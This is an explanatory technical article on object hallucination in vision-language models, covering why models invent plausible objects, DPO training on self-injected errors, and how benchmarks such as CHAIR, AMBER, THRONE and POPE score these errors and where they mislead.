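# Hallucination benchmarks for vision-language models and the evaluation of training on injected errors

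## What is object hallucination, and how can a model be trained on injected errors?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. When asked to describe a photograph, it often states or implies that an object is present when it is not, an error researchers call object hallucination. The term goes back to *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* by Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), who studied earlier programs that wrote one short sentence per image. They pointed out that the error is a particular concern for visually impaired people, many of whom would rather have a correct caption than a complete one.

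*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, using a photograph of a black cat on a green couch. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, described the cat and the couch but added a dining table in the background with a few books on it, and a chair close to the couch. Lu and colleagues mark the table, the books and the chair as false. A reader without the picture would have no reason to doubt the description, because living rooms often contain tables, chairs and books.

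False objects are usually plausible in this way. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) examined the objects that four models wrongly reported in photographs containing a dining table. Between 56% and 66% of these false objects belonged to the ten kinds of object that most often appear with dining tables. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lu and colleagues found that 68% of false objects were among the five that most often appear with the objects it had named correctly. They also report that 98% of false objects co-occur with a correct one, but this is a weak test because most pairs of common household objects appear together somewhere.

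### How the models work

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, a simple example. Its encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. The encoder turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 features, or 576 lists of numbers (*Imp*, 2024, a paper on smaller models of the same design). The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each list to the size that the language model uses for a word. The language model (Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters in the 7B version) then receives the converted features together with the user's prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

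In training, the connector first learned from 558,000 images with accompanying text. The connector and the language model then learned together from 665,000 examples of instructions and answers, while the encoder stayed fixed. GPT-4 wrote about 158,000 of these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without receiving the images. Li and colleagues suspect that text of this kind contains invented details and that models learn from it to invent details too. Liu and colleagues put more weight on resolution. They found that false content in detailed descriptions fell markedly when the model received larger images, and they suggest that a model learns to hallucinate when its training text describes details too fine for it to make out.

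LLaVA-1.5-7B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, yet most methods for reducing hallucination still report results on it. Its training data are public, and eight processors can train it in about a day. Lu and colleagues call it "a widely used baseline", and *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, August 2026) also uses it for its method. The shared baseline makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show how far a gain on this model would carry over to a current commercial system.

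### Why language habits can override the image

At every step the language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the image features, the prompt and the text so far. After a few sentences about a couch in a living room, the words "in the background, there is a" make "dining table" a likely continuation whatever the photograph shows. Rohrbach and colleagues separated the influence of the image from that of the text in the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where the fork was false. A classifier given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The fork came from the text, since a language model given only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl.

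More recent work has found the same tendency in vision-language models. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether certain objects were in an image, and compared its output probabilities with those its language model produced without the image. The two sets of probabilities were much closer when the answer was wrong (a divergence of 0.11, where 0 means identical) than when it was right (0.28).

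Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested models on images that conflict with expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept only the cases in which a model without the image favoured the expected answer. With the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer matched what was shown in 73% of cases and the expected answer in the rest. Across the eleven open models tested, the share matching the image ranged from 64% to 82%. Nearly all of these models relied more on expectation when the image was blurred or the expectation was stronger. Three commercial models from 2026 also relied less on the image as its quality fell. However, image quality and the strength of the expectation explain only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases.

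Language habits may also matter less for other kinds of error. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) found that the visual signal explained false attributes, such as the wrong colour or material, better than what the model predicts without an image, so some hallucinations are probably errors in visual perception.

### COCO, precision and recall

Counting false objects requires photographs whose contents somebody has already listed. Most tests take theirs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 photographs from the photo site Flickr, introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). To find cluttered everyday scenes, Lin and colleagues searched for pairs of things, such as "dog + car". The average photograph contains objects from 3.5 classes. Eight paid workers looked for the classes in each photograph, and other workers outlined the individual objects.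 Each photograph has five written captions.

Lin and colleagues planned 91 classes for COCO but released labels for 80. They left out windows, doors and mirrors because these were ambiguous and hard to label, and desks because they were confused with dining tables. Rohrbach and colleagues noted that people also use "table" for coffee tables and side tables, but COCO's object labels cover only dining tables. In a test that relies on these labels, a correct mention of a coffee table can therefore look like an error, and an invented window cannot be checked because windows have no label.

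Precision is the fraction of the objects mentioned in a description that are on the list of true objects, and recall is the fraction of the listed objects that the description mentions. Suppose a photograph is labelled with a cat, couch, potted plant, television and remote control, and a model mentions a cat, couch, potted plant and dining table. Three of the four objects it mentions are in the labels, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. It mentions three of the five labelled objects, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, and it is low whenever either part is low. A description that reads only "a cat" would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.20.

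The same measures apply to yes-or-no questions. Precision is then the share of yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of objects present in the image for which the model answers yes.

Reporting both can change what a result means. Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and put them to its image encoder alone, which was right 83% of the time. They conclude that the encoder detects the objects and that the errors come mainly from the language model. But they also report a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. If "present" is the positive answer, as usual, these figures imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects that were in the photograph. Always answering "present" would have scored almost as well as the encoder, which was right about absent objects only about one time in seven. The test mostly covered objects that LLaVA-1.5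 had missed, so it is weak evidence about objects that the model invents.

### Descriptions and yes-or-no questions

A model can hallucinate in a free-form description or in its answer to a direct question such as "Is there a dining table in the image?". CHAIR is the oldest test that counts errors in free-form descriptions, and POPE is the best-known test that counts errors in yes-or-no answers.

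Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *THRONE* that a model's answers to questions about an image often contradict its description of that image. In one example, a model correctly answers that a picture of a fruit shop contains no apples or oranges, but mentions both when asked to describe the picture. The error can also be in the answer instead of the description. LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on the back of a moving car without mentioning a traffic light, but wrongly said yes when asked if there was one. Among the models tested, those that made fewer errors of one kind often made more of the other.

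Liu and colleagues' use of larger images may be another example. They report that false content in descriptions fell markedly, but the F1 score on yes-or-no questions rose by at most half a point for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore recommends testing any method for reducing visual hallucination on both descriptions and yes-or-no questions.

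### Training on preference pairs

One way to reduce these errors is to train a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. For the cat photograph, the better response might end after mentioning the couch, while the worse one also mentions the dining table.

Developers used to exploit such pairs in two steps. They trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single step can pursue the same objective. Their method, DPO, minimises the following loss, written here for a model that takes images:

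$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v,x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid v,x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *v* is the image, *x* the prompt, *y*⁺ the better response and *y*⁻ the worse one. *p*θ is the probability of a response under the model in training, and *p*ref is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began, and the bracket compares that change for the two responses. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is the model's probability that the better response is preferred. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

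The number β sets how close the model stays to the reference. With a large β, a small shift in the probabilities brings the loss near zero, and further training then changes the model little. With a small β, the model has to move further from the reference to lower the loss as much. Lu et al. and Ko et al. both use 0.1.

A pair with made-up log-probabilities shows the arithmetic. Long responses have very low probabilities, so the logarithms are large negative numbers.

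| | Log-probability of better response | Log-probability of worse response | Value of the bracket | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −62 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome A | −58 | −70 | 2 − (−8) = 10 | 0.313 |
| After training, outcome B | −64 | −76 | −4 − (−14) = 10 | 0.313 |

In outcome A, the better response becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, as intended. In outcome B, both become less likely, the worse one by more, yet the loss is the same as in A. This is because the DPO loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the two responses change relative to each other. If the model now avoids the sentence about the dining table, the loss does not determine what it will write instead.

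The loss also doesn't require the preference to depend on the image, because it treats image and text as a single input. Ko and colleagues trained models on pairs that came with a helpful caption, then removed the caption and found that the strength of the preference hardly changed. They kept the image throughout, so their result concerns only captions.

To get the worse responses, developers have usually relied on human annotators or a stronger model to find errors. In Lu and colleagues' method, Autonomous Preference Alignment via Self-Injection (APASI), the model makes the worse response itself by inserting sentences about plausible but absent objects into its own description. DPO then trains the model to prefer the original. Evaluating this is difficult because the original may also mention absent objects, and because the injected errors closely resemble the ones that benchmarks count.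 A better score could therefore come from closer attention to the image or from a learned tendency to avoid mentioning commonly hallucinated objects.

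## How are invented objects counted in a written description?

Most tests of free-form descriptions follow CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program picks out the words in a description that name objects, then checks each one against a list of the objects in the photograph. This is cheap to run and needs no human judge, but the result depends on how the program recognises objects, how complete the list is and how long the description is.

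### CHAIR step by step

The researcher gives the model a photograph with a prompt such as "Please help me describe the image in detail." A program splits the model's description into words and turns plurals into singulars. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO classes, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule covers two-word names such as "hot dog" so that the program doesn't also record a dog. The program ignores words that match none of the 80 classes.

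The list of true objects combines COCO's object labels with its five human captions, which the program processes in the same way. Captions allow for words that people use loosely, so a model that correctly reports a coffee table is not marked wrong if a caption mentions a table. People rarely mention everything they see, and the labels add objects that the captions leave out. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone overstated hallucination rates.

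CHAIR produces two numbers, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{mentions of objects not in the image}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{descriptions with at least one such mention}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

The "i" stands for instance and the "s" for sentence, since captions in 2018 were one sentence long. For current models, the "s" refers to the whole description.

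Suppose a model describes two photographs. For the first it writes "A cat is lying on a couch next to a remote control, with a dining table behind it", but there is no table in the photograph. For the second it writes "A player is eating a hot dog", which is correct.

| Photograph | Objects the program finds | Objects not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat, couch, remote control, dining table | dining table |
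| Player | person, hot dog | none |

One of the six mentions is false, so CHAIR-i is 1/6, or 16.7%. One of the two descriptions contains a false object, so CHAIR-s is 50%.

CHAIR-i counts mentions, not distinct objects, as Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. If the first description continued with "The cat looks relaxed", it would contain seven mentions and CHAIR-i would fall to 14.3%, even though the description would still include the invented table. If it mentioned the table again instead, CHAIR-i would rise to 28.6%. CHAIR-s would stay at 50% in both cases.

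CHAIR-s is more sensitive to length. If each mention had an independent 5% chance of being false, a description with two mentions would contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with twelve mentions about 46% of the time. According to Kaul and colleagues, current models write about ten times as much text as an ordinary caption, so their scores are hard to compare with those from 2018. Rohrbach and colleagues found false objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions from the programs they tested, while Compagnoni and colleagues report 50.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

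### What word matching gets wrong

Some of the errors that CHAIR counts are not errors. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a fruit shop, which a model described as attractively arranged for customers. The photograph showed no people and the description did not claim any, but the program matched "customers" to the class "person" and recorded a false object. It also counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair. The procedure does not check for negation, so "there is no dog in the picture" would count as a mention of a dog.

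CHAIR misses other inventions. In an example from Compagnoni and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B described a photograph of a woman painting a wall and added a chair and two other people. CHAIR would count the chair but not the people, because it compares only object classes and the image does contain a person. It would also miss an invented lamp, since lamps are not among its 80 classes, and it does not detect errors in colour, number or position.

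A model can also give a real object the wrong name. One description in Compagnoni and colleagues' paper calls a volleyball a frisbee, and CHAIR would count this the same as an invented frisbee. Such confusions seem to be rare. Kaul and colleagues had a person check 71 false objects from 90 descriptions, and 69 were inventions while only two were plausible confusions with something similar.

A more basic problem is that CHAIR does not penalize a description for leaving objects out. CHAIR-i is one minus precision, and neither CHAIR score includes recall. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could answer "A natural scene" for every photograph, name one object correctly in the entire test, and receive a perfect score of zero. A CHAIR score should therefore be reported with a measure of coverage, such as recall or F1.

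### Images, prompts and length limits

Recent papers usually compute CHAIR on 500 photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), for example, draws them at random and limits the model to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) sets the same limit and uses the "Please help me describe" prompt quoted above, which it calls standard. With random selection, two papers may use different photographs even when their set-ups sound identical.

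The length limit matters a great deal. Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, tested an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with two limits:

| Limit | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 56.2% | 18.3% | 70.6% |
| 64 tokens | 25.2% | 8.3% | 68.5% |

Stopping the model earlier more than halved both hallucination rates, a larger improvement than many methods achieve, and F1 hardly changed. One reason is that false objects tend to appear in the middle and later parts of descriptions, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *AMBER*.

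Length cannot explain every difference between papers, though. Compagnoni and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5-7B at 50.6% and 13.9%. These rates are lower than those Jo and colleagues give at 128 tokens, even though such a short limit should, if anything, have lowered Jo and colleagues' rates. These scores are most useful for comparing methods within one paper, where everything else is the same.

The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect, because it changes how much a model writes. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, replaced "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image." The average description from one version of InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, shrank from 81 words to 11, and its share of false objects fell from 8.5% to 3.1%. Otter, another open model, wrote more with the new wording, and its share of false objects rose from 10.2%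 to 12.8%.

### Object HalBench

Object HalBench keeps COCO's classes but uses a language model instead of word matching. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe the usual version in *RLHF-V*, a paper on training with human corrections. This version requests detailed descriptions of 300 random photographs from COCO's validation set. The requests are worded in eight different ways, which should make the result depend less on any one prompt.

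ChatGPT then receives the request and the description, but not the photograph. It is told to list the visible objects that the description explicitly mentions, without their colours or materials, and to return an empty list if there are none. A program compares this list with the COCO annotations. Asking for visible objects should exclude the customers of the fruit shop. Yu and colleagues found that ChatGPT missed fewer objects and made fewer false matches than exact word matching.

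The test reports the share of object mentions that are false and the share of responses that contain a false object. Yu and colleagues calculate the second share only over responses that mention at least one COCO object. Other papers may divide by all responses, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) reports both versions. If 240 of 300 responses mention a COCO object and 60 contain a false one, the rate is 25% of the responses that mention an object and 20% of all responses. Leaving out responses that mention no object prevents a model from lowering its rate by adding responses too vague to name anything.

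Object HalBench relies on ChatGPT, which its developer can change or withdraw, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a measurement. The benchmark still ignores everything outside the 80 classes and doesn't measure coverage. In Yu and colleagues' results, for example, their model had false objects in 12.2% of responses and GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, in 13.6%. The two scores are close, but GPT-4V's responses named 2.1 times as many objects.

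### The descriptions in AMBER

AMBER adds coverage and uses its own labels. Wang and colleagues collected 1,004 images from COCO's 2014 test set, whose labels are not public, and from the free photo site Unsplash. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as carpet and floor, and discarded images that were too hard to label fully. The labels cover 337 kinds of object, over four times as many as COCO's. For each image, the annotators also listed absent objects that a model was likely to hallucinate.

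The prompt is "Describe this image.", with no limit on length. A standard language toolkit extracts the nouns from the answer, and the program keeps those that appear somewhere in AMBER's labels, which removes words such as "picture" and "side". Let *M* be the objects mentioned, *A* the objects that annotators saw in the image and *H* the absent objects they expected a model to imagine. The four measures for one description are:

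$$\text{CHAIR} = 1-\frac{|M\cap A|}{|M|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|M\cap A|}{|A|}$$

$$\text{Hal} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if CHAIR} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

Here |*M*| is the number of objects in *M*, and *M* ∩ *A* is the set of objects in both *M* and *A*. Cover measures how fully the description covers the objects in the image. Like CHAIR-s, Hal averaged over all images is the share of descriptions with a false object.

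Suppose the annotators had listed a cat, couch, remote control, potted plant, television and floor in the cat photograph, and had expected models to wrongly mention a dining table. The description above mentions four objects, three of them correctly. CHAIR is 25%, Cover is 3/6 or 50%, Hal is 1 and Cog is 25%.

AMBER calculates these values for each image and then averages them, whereas the original CHAIR first adds up the mentions from all images. For the descriptions of the cat and the player, averaging gives (25% + 0%)/2 = 12.5% instead of 16.7%. Averaging by image gives less weight to long descriptions, which usually contain more errors.

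Wang and colleagues' results for four of the models they tested illustrate why one number is not enough (all values are percentages):

| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 2.6 |

Whether GPT-4V or Qwen-VL hallucinates less depends on the measure. GPT-4V invented a smaller share of the objects it mentioned, but more of its descriptions contained at least one invented object. It also covered far more of each image, and every additional object is another chance to make a mistake.

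Compagnoni and colleagues describe Cog as the proportion of false objects that match the annotators' expectations, but in Wang and colleagues' formula it is a proportion of all objects mentioned. Under that formula, LLaVA-1.5's Cog score of 4.2% and its 7.8% rate of false objects mean that roughly half of the objects it invented were on the annotators' lists. This fits the earlier finding that false objects are usually plausible ones.

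AMBER needs no language model to judge the answers, but its noun extraction makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that the toolkit can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit and count the "water" in "water bottle" as a false object. AMBER scores descriptions only for whether objects exist, and uses separate yes-or-no questions to test attributes and relations. Some of its photographs come from COCO, so a good AMBER score is not fully independent evidence that a model does well on other kinds of image.

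### One model, three sets of scores

Papers often use the names CHAIR-i and CHAIR-s for all of these tests. Compagnoni and colleagues report the following values for the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Test | Images | Who or what finds the objects | False mentions | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR on COCO | 500 | word matching with synonyms | 13.9% | 50.6% |
| Object HalBench | 300 | GPT-3.5 | 25.6% | 47.4% |
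| AMBER | 1,004 | noun extraction | 7.6% | 35.0% |

The share of false mentions on Object HalBench is nearly twice that on CHAIR, although the share of descriptions with errors is about the same on both. Repetition may partly explain the difference. A description of a cat tends to name the cat several times, and CHAIR's word matching counts each mention as correct, while the language model that lists objects for Object HalBench probably names the cat once. AMBER's lower figures are probably due in part to its wider set of labels, which allows a correctly described floor or carpet to count as a true object.

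Lu and colleagues evaluate APASI, the self-injection method, on a test they call "Object-Hal". Despite the similar name, this is CHAIR on 500 COCO images, not Object HalBench. APASI's score is not directly comparable with Object HalBench scores from other papers because the two tests use different photographs and different ways of finding objects.

### Beyond a fixed list of objects

Two tests from 2024 try to remove the limit of 80 classes. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues introduced OpenCHAIR in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*. They had a language model write varied captions and an image generator turn them into pictures. To score a description of a picture, a language model decides whether the original caption supports each object the description names. An invented lamp or violin can therefore count as an error without being on a predefined list of objects.

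OpenCHAIR's weakness is that it uses a short caption in place of a full list of the image's contents. The image generator may add things that the caption doesn't mention, and the judge can only guess whether a model that reports them is right. Scores on OpenCHAIR are also much higher than on AMBER. Yan and colleagues measured 47.0% on OpenCHAIR for the InstructBLIP version that scored 8.5% on AMBER, with descriptions of similar length. The two tests use different images, so the gap can't be attributed to scoring alone, but it means their scores can't be compared directly.

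In *ALOHa*, by Petryk, Chan and colleagues, a language model extracts the objects from the description and from human captions of the same image. The objects in the captions count as true, and an object detector can add more. A program then measures how close in meaning each object in the description is to each true object, and pairs them so that the total similarity is as high as possible. An object in the description with no close match is probably a hallucination.

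ALOHa therefore needs neither a fixed vocabulary nor a hand-made list of synonyms. But closeness in meaning is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a threshold below which an object counts as false. Words for related things can also be close in meaning, so an invented fork may be missed if the picture contains a spoon.

### Questioning the description

In THRONE, Kaul and colleagues address the problem of context. They ask a vision-language model to describe each of the 5,000 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set. They then give each description, without the photograph, to a small open language model and ask whether the image contains each of 80 object classes, such as a dining table. A language model can recognise that a display arranged for customers does not imply that any customers are present.

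Such models make mistakes, and Kaul and colleagues found that different sizes of the same model, or different wordings of the same question, could give opposite answers. So they use three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of language models from Google, and three wordings, which gives nine answers per class. The description counts as saying that the object is there if all nine answers are yes, and as not saying so if all nine are no. They leave mixed results out of the score, which affects about 3% of cases for most models. Testing one vision-language model takes 5,000 × 80 × 9 = 3.6 million answers.

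THRONE compares the agreed answers with COCO's labels and calculates precision and recall for each class. It then combines the two in a score that gives precision more weight than F1 does:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A description with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60 has an F0.5 of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.67. One with perfect precision and a recall of only 0.20 has an F0.5 of 0.56, but it would get a perfect score on CHAIR, which doesn't measure recall.

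Kaul and colleagues estimate from a human check that THRONE misjudges 4.3% of objects and CHAIR 8.8%. Many of THRONE's errors come from differences in definition. COCO's class "tv" includes computer monitors, but a language model given a description of a monitor will answer that there is no television, so THRONE records the monitor as missed. A rule for this class would solve the problem, but Kaul and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-made rules so that the method could work with other sets of labels. They also ran it on Objects365, which has a larger vocabulary, but objects outside the chosen labels still go uncounted.

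### Letting a language model give the grade

MMHal-Bench, which Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), grades answers instead of counting invented objects. It consists of 96 photographs from the OpenImages collection, each with a question. Some questions ask for a description, while others concern attributes, numbers or positions. GPT-4 receives the question, the model's answer, a human answer and a few labels for the objects in the photograph. It grades the model's answer from 0 to 6, based on how informative it is and whether it contains a hallucination. An answer graded below 3 counts as hallucinated.

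GPT-4 grading covers errors that CHAIR cannot detect, such as a wrong colour, but GPT-4 is not given the photograph. If an answer mentions a real object that is missing from both the labels and the human answer, GPT-4 cannot reliably confirm that it is there. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this test because the test's annotations were incomplete. They used GPT-4's grades only for informativeness and had people judge the hallucinations.

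The test also has only 96 questions, so a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in either direction. Most differences between similar models could therefore be due to chance.

Even so, a method's improvement can look smaller on a broader test. Yu and colleagues trained a model called Muffin on human corrections of its errors. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On MMHal-Bench, where people looked for hallucinations of every kind, the share of responses with a hallucination fell only from 68.8% to 52.1%.

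## What do yes-or-no questions about objects measure?

A model describing an image can avoid errors by mentioning few objects, but in a yes-or-no test the researcher chooses the objects. The best-known test of this kind is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. A POPE score depends on what the model can recognise, but also on which absent objects the questions name, how accurate COCO's labels are and how readily the model answers yes.

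### How POPE works

Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 photographs with more than three labelled objects from COCO's validation set. For each photograph they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The correct answer is yes for three of the questions, which are about objects in COCO's labels for that photograph, and no for the other three, which are about objects not in the labels.

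The test has three versions, called splits. All three use the same photographs and the same yes questions, and only the absent objects differ:

| Split | How the three absent objects are chosen | Possible question about the cat on the couch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | at random from the classes not labelled in the photograph | Is there a giraffe? |
| Popular | the most frequent classes in the whole collection that are not labelled in the photograph | Is there a person? |
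| Adversarial | the classes that most often appear together with the labelled objects but are not labelled here | Is there a dining table? |

Each split has 1,500 yes questions and 1,500 no questions. The popular and adversarial splits target the objects that models most often hallucinate, and they are harder. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% on the random split, 81.4% on the popular split and 74.4% on the adversarial split.

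Papers that report POPE scores don't all use the same questions. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses a version with 27,000 questions, which adds photographs from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. *RelCheck* (2026) uses only 500 questions per split. Researchers also read the answers in different ways. Some let the model write a reply and search it for "yes" or "no", which fails when the reply contains neither word. Others compare the scores the model gives to one token for yes and one for no before it writes anything. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) audits these practices and treats the choice between them as a separate source of error.

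### Accuracy, F1 and the yes-ratio

In POPE, yes is the positive answer. A true positive (TP) is a correct yes, a false positive (FP) is a yes about an absent object, and a false negative (FN) is a no about an object that is there. Only false positives are hallucinations in the sense used here. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other two measures are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \qquad \text{yes-ratio} = \frac{TP + FP}{\text{all questions}}$$

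Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main score. A model that ignores the image and always answers yes has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives. Its accuracy is 50%, but its F1 is 3,000/4,500, or 66.7%. A model that ignores the image and always answers no also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is zero.

Several early models answered yes to all or nearly all questions. Multimodal-GPT answered yes to every question on the popular and adversarial splits. The original LLaVA answered yes to 99.1% of questions on the adversarial split, and its F1 of 67.0% was almost exactly what a model would get by always answering yes.

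This also weakens one argument for POPE. Li and colleagues conclude that POPE is more stable than CHAIR because the original LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIR-i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four description prompts. But a model that answers yes to nearly everything will score about 66.7% however the question is worded, so the experiment doesn't show how stable POPE is for a model that can tell which objects are present.

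Newer models do discriminate, and their counts show how F1 works in practice. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, published the counts for 17 open models, including these two:

| Model and split | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 | Yes-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, random | 1,402 | 60 | 95.9% | 94.7% | 48.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B, popular | 1,402 | 229 | 86.0% | 89.6% | 54.4% |
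| InternVL2.5-26B, adversarial | 1,402 | 361 | 79.5% | 85.9% | 58.8% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, random | 1,195 | 10 | 99.2% | 88.4% | 40.2% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, popular | 1,195 | 46 | 96.3% | 87.2% | 41.4% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, adversarial | 1,195 | 64 | 94.9% | 86.6% | 42.0% |

InternVL2.5-26B has 1,402 true positives and 98 false negatives on every split, because the yes questions don't change. On the random split, F1 is 2,804/(2,804 + 60 + 98) = 94.7%. On the adversarial split, it is 2,804/(2,804 + 361 + 98) = 85.9%. The adversarial split has six times as many hallucinations (361 compared with 60), but F1 is less than nine points lower.

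On the adversarial split, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered yes for 24% of absent objects and PaliGemma2-3B for 4%, yet their F1 scores differ by less than a point. Their F1 scores are close because PaliGemma2-3B missed 305 objects that COCO lists, and F1 penalizes a missed object as heavily as an invented one. The false-positive rate is therefore a better measure than F1 of how often a model hallucinates.

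### Gains from a shift towards yes or no

A model can also improve its score by changing how readily it says yes, without getting better at telling present objects from absent ones. The clearest evidence comes from contrastive decoding, a family of training-free methods. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), for example, runs the model on the real image and on a distorted copy, and favours words that the real image makes more likely.

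*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that, on POPE's random split with COCO photographs, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and the yes-ratio from 39.2% to 46.4%, closer to the 50% that a perfect model would have. On adversarial questions about GQA photographs, the yes-ratio was already 54.0% without VCD. VCD raised it to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. VCD raised the yes-ratio in both cases, but accuracy improved only where the ratio had started below 50%.

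*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports a more direct test. In place of the contrastive method, the test added a single number to the gap between LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores for yes and no on every question. Because the number is the same for every question, it carries no information about any particular image. With the best value, 0.84, the model answers yes once yes has about 30% of the combined probability of yes and no, instead of 50%. This raised accuracy on POPE from 85.5% to 86.9%, while the best contrastive method reached 85.9%. The number was chosen for its accuracy on the same questions, so it would be unfair to present this as a rival method, but the result shows that a gain of about a point on POPE can come entirely from a shift in the yes-ratio.

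Training on preference pairs can also shift a model's bias towards yes or no. *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards yes on NaturalBench, a test of paired images and questions, before preference training and towards no afterwards. *VaPR* attributes this to better perception and reasoning. However, better perception should bring a model's share of yes answers closer to the true share, so a model that ends up favouring no may have acquired the opposite bias.

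Preference training can also raise the yes-ratio. Neuhaus and Hein's tables include a version of InternVL2.5-26B with further preference training (marked MPO). Its average yes-ratio on POPE is 58.3%, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version, and it has 506 false positives on the adversarial split instead of 361. The direction of the shift probably depends on what the preferred responses have in common. Reports of a POPE score after any preference training, including self-injection, should therefore include the yes-ratio before and after training.

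### Errors in POPE's answers

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels. Neuhaus and Hein had two people look at all 500 photographs again and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous:

| POPE's answer | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (same in all splits) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
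| No, adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No, all splits | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

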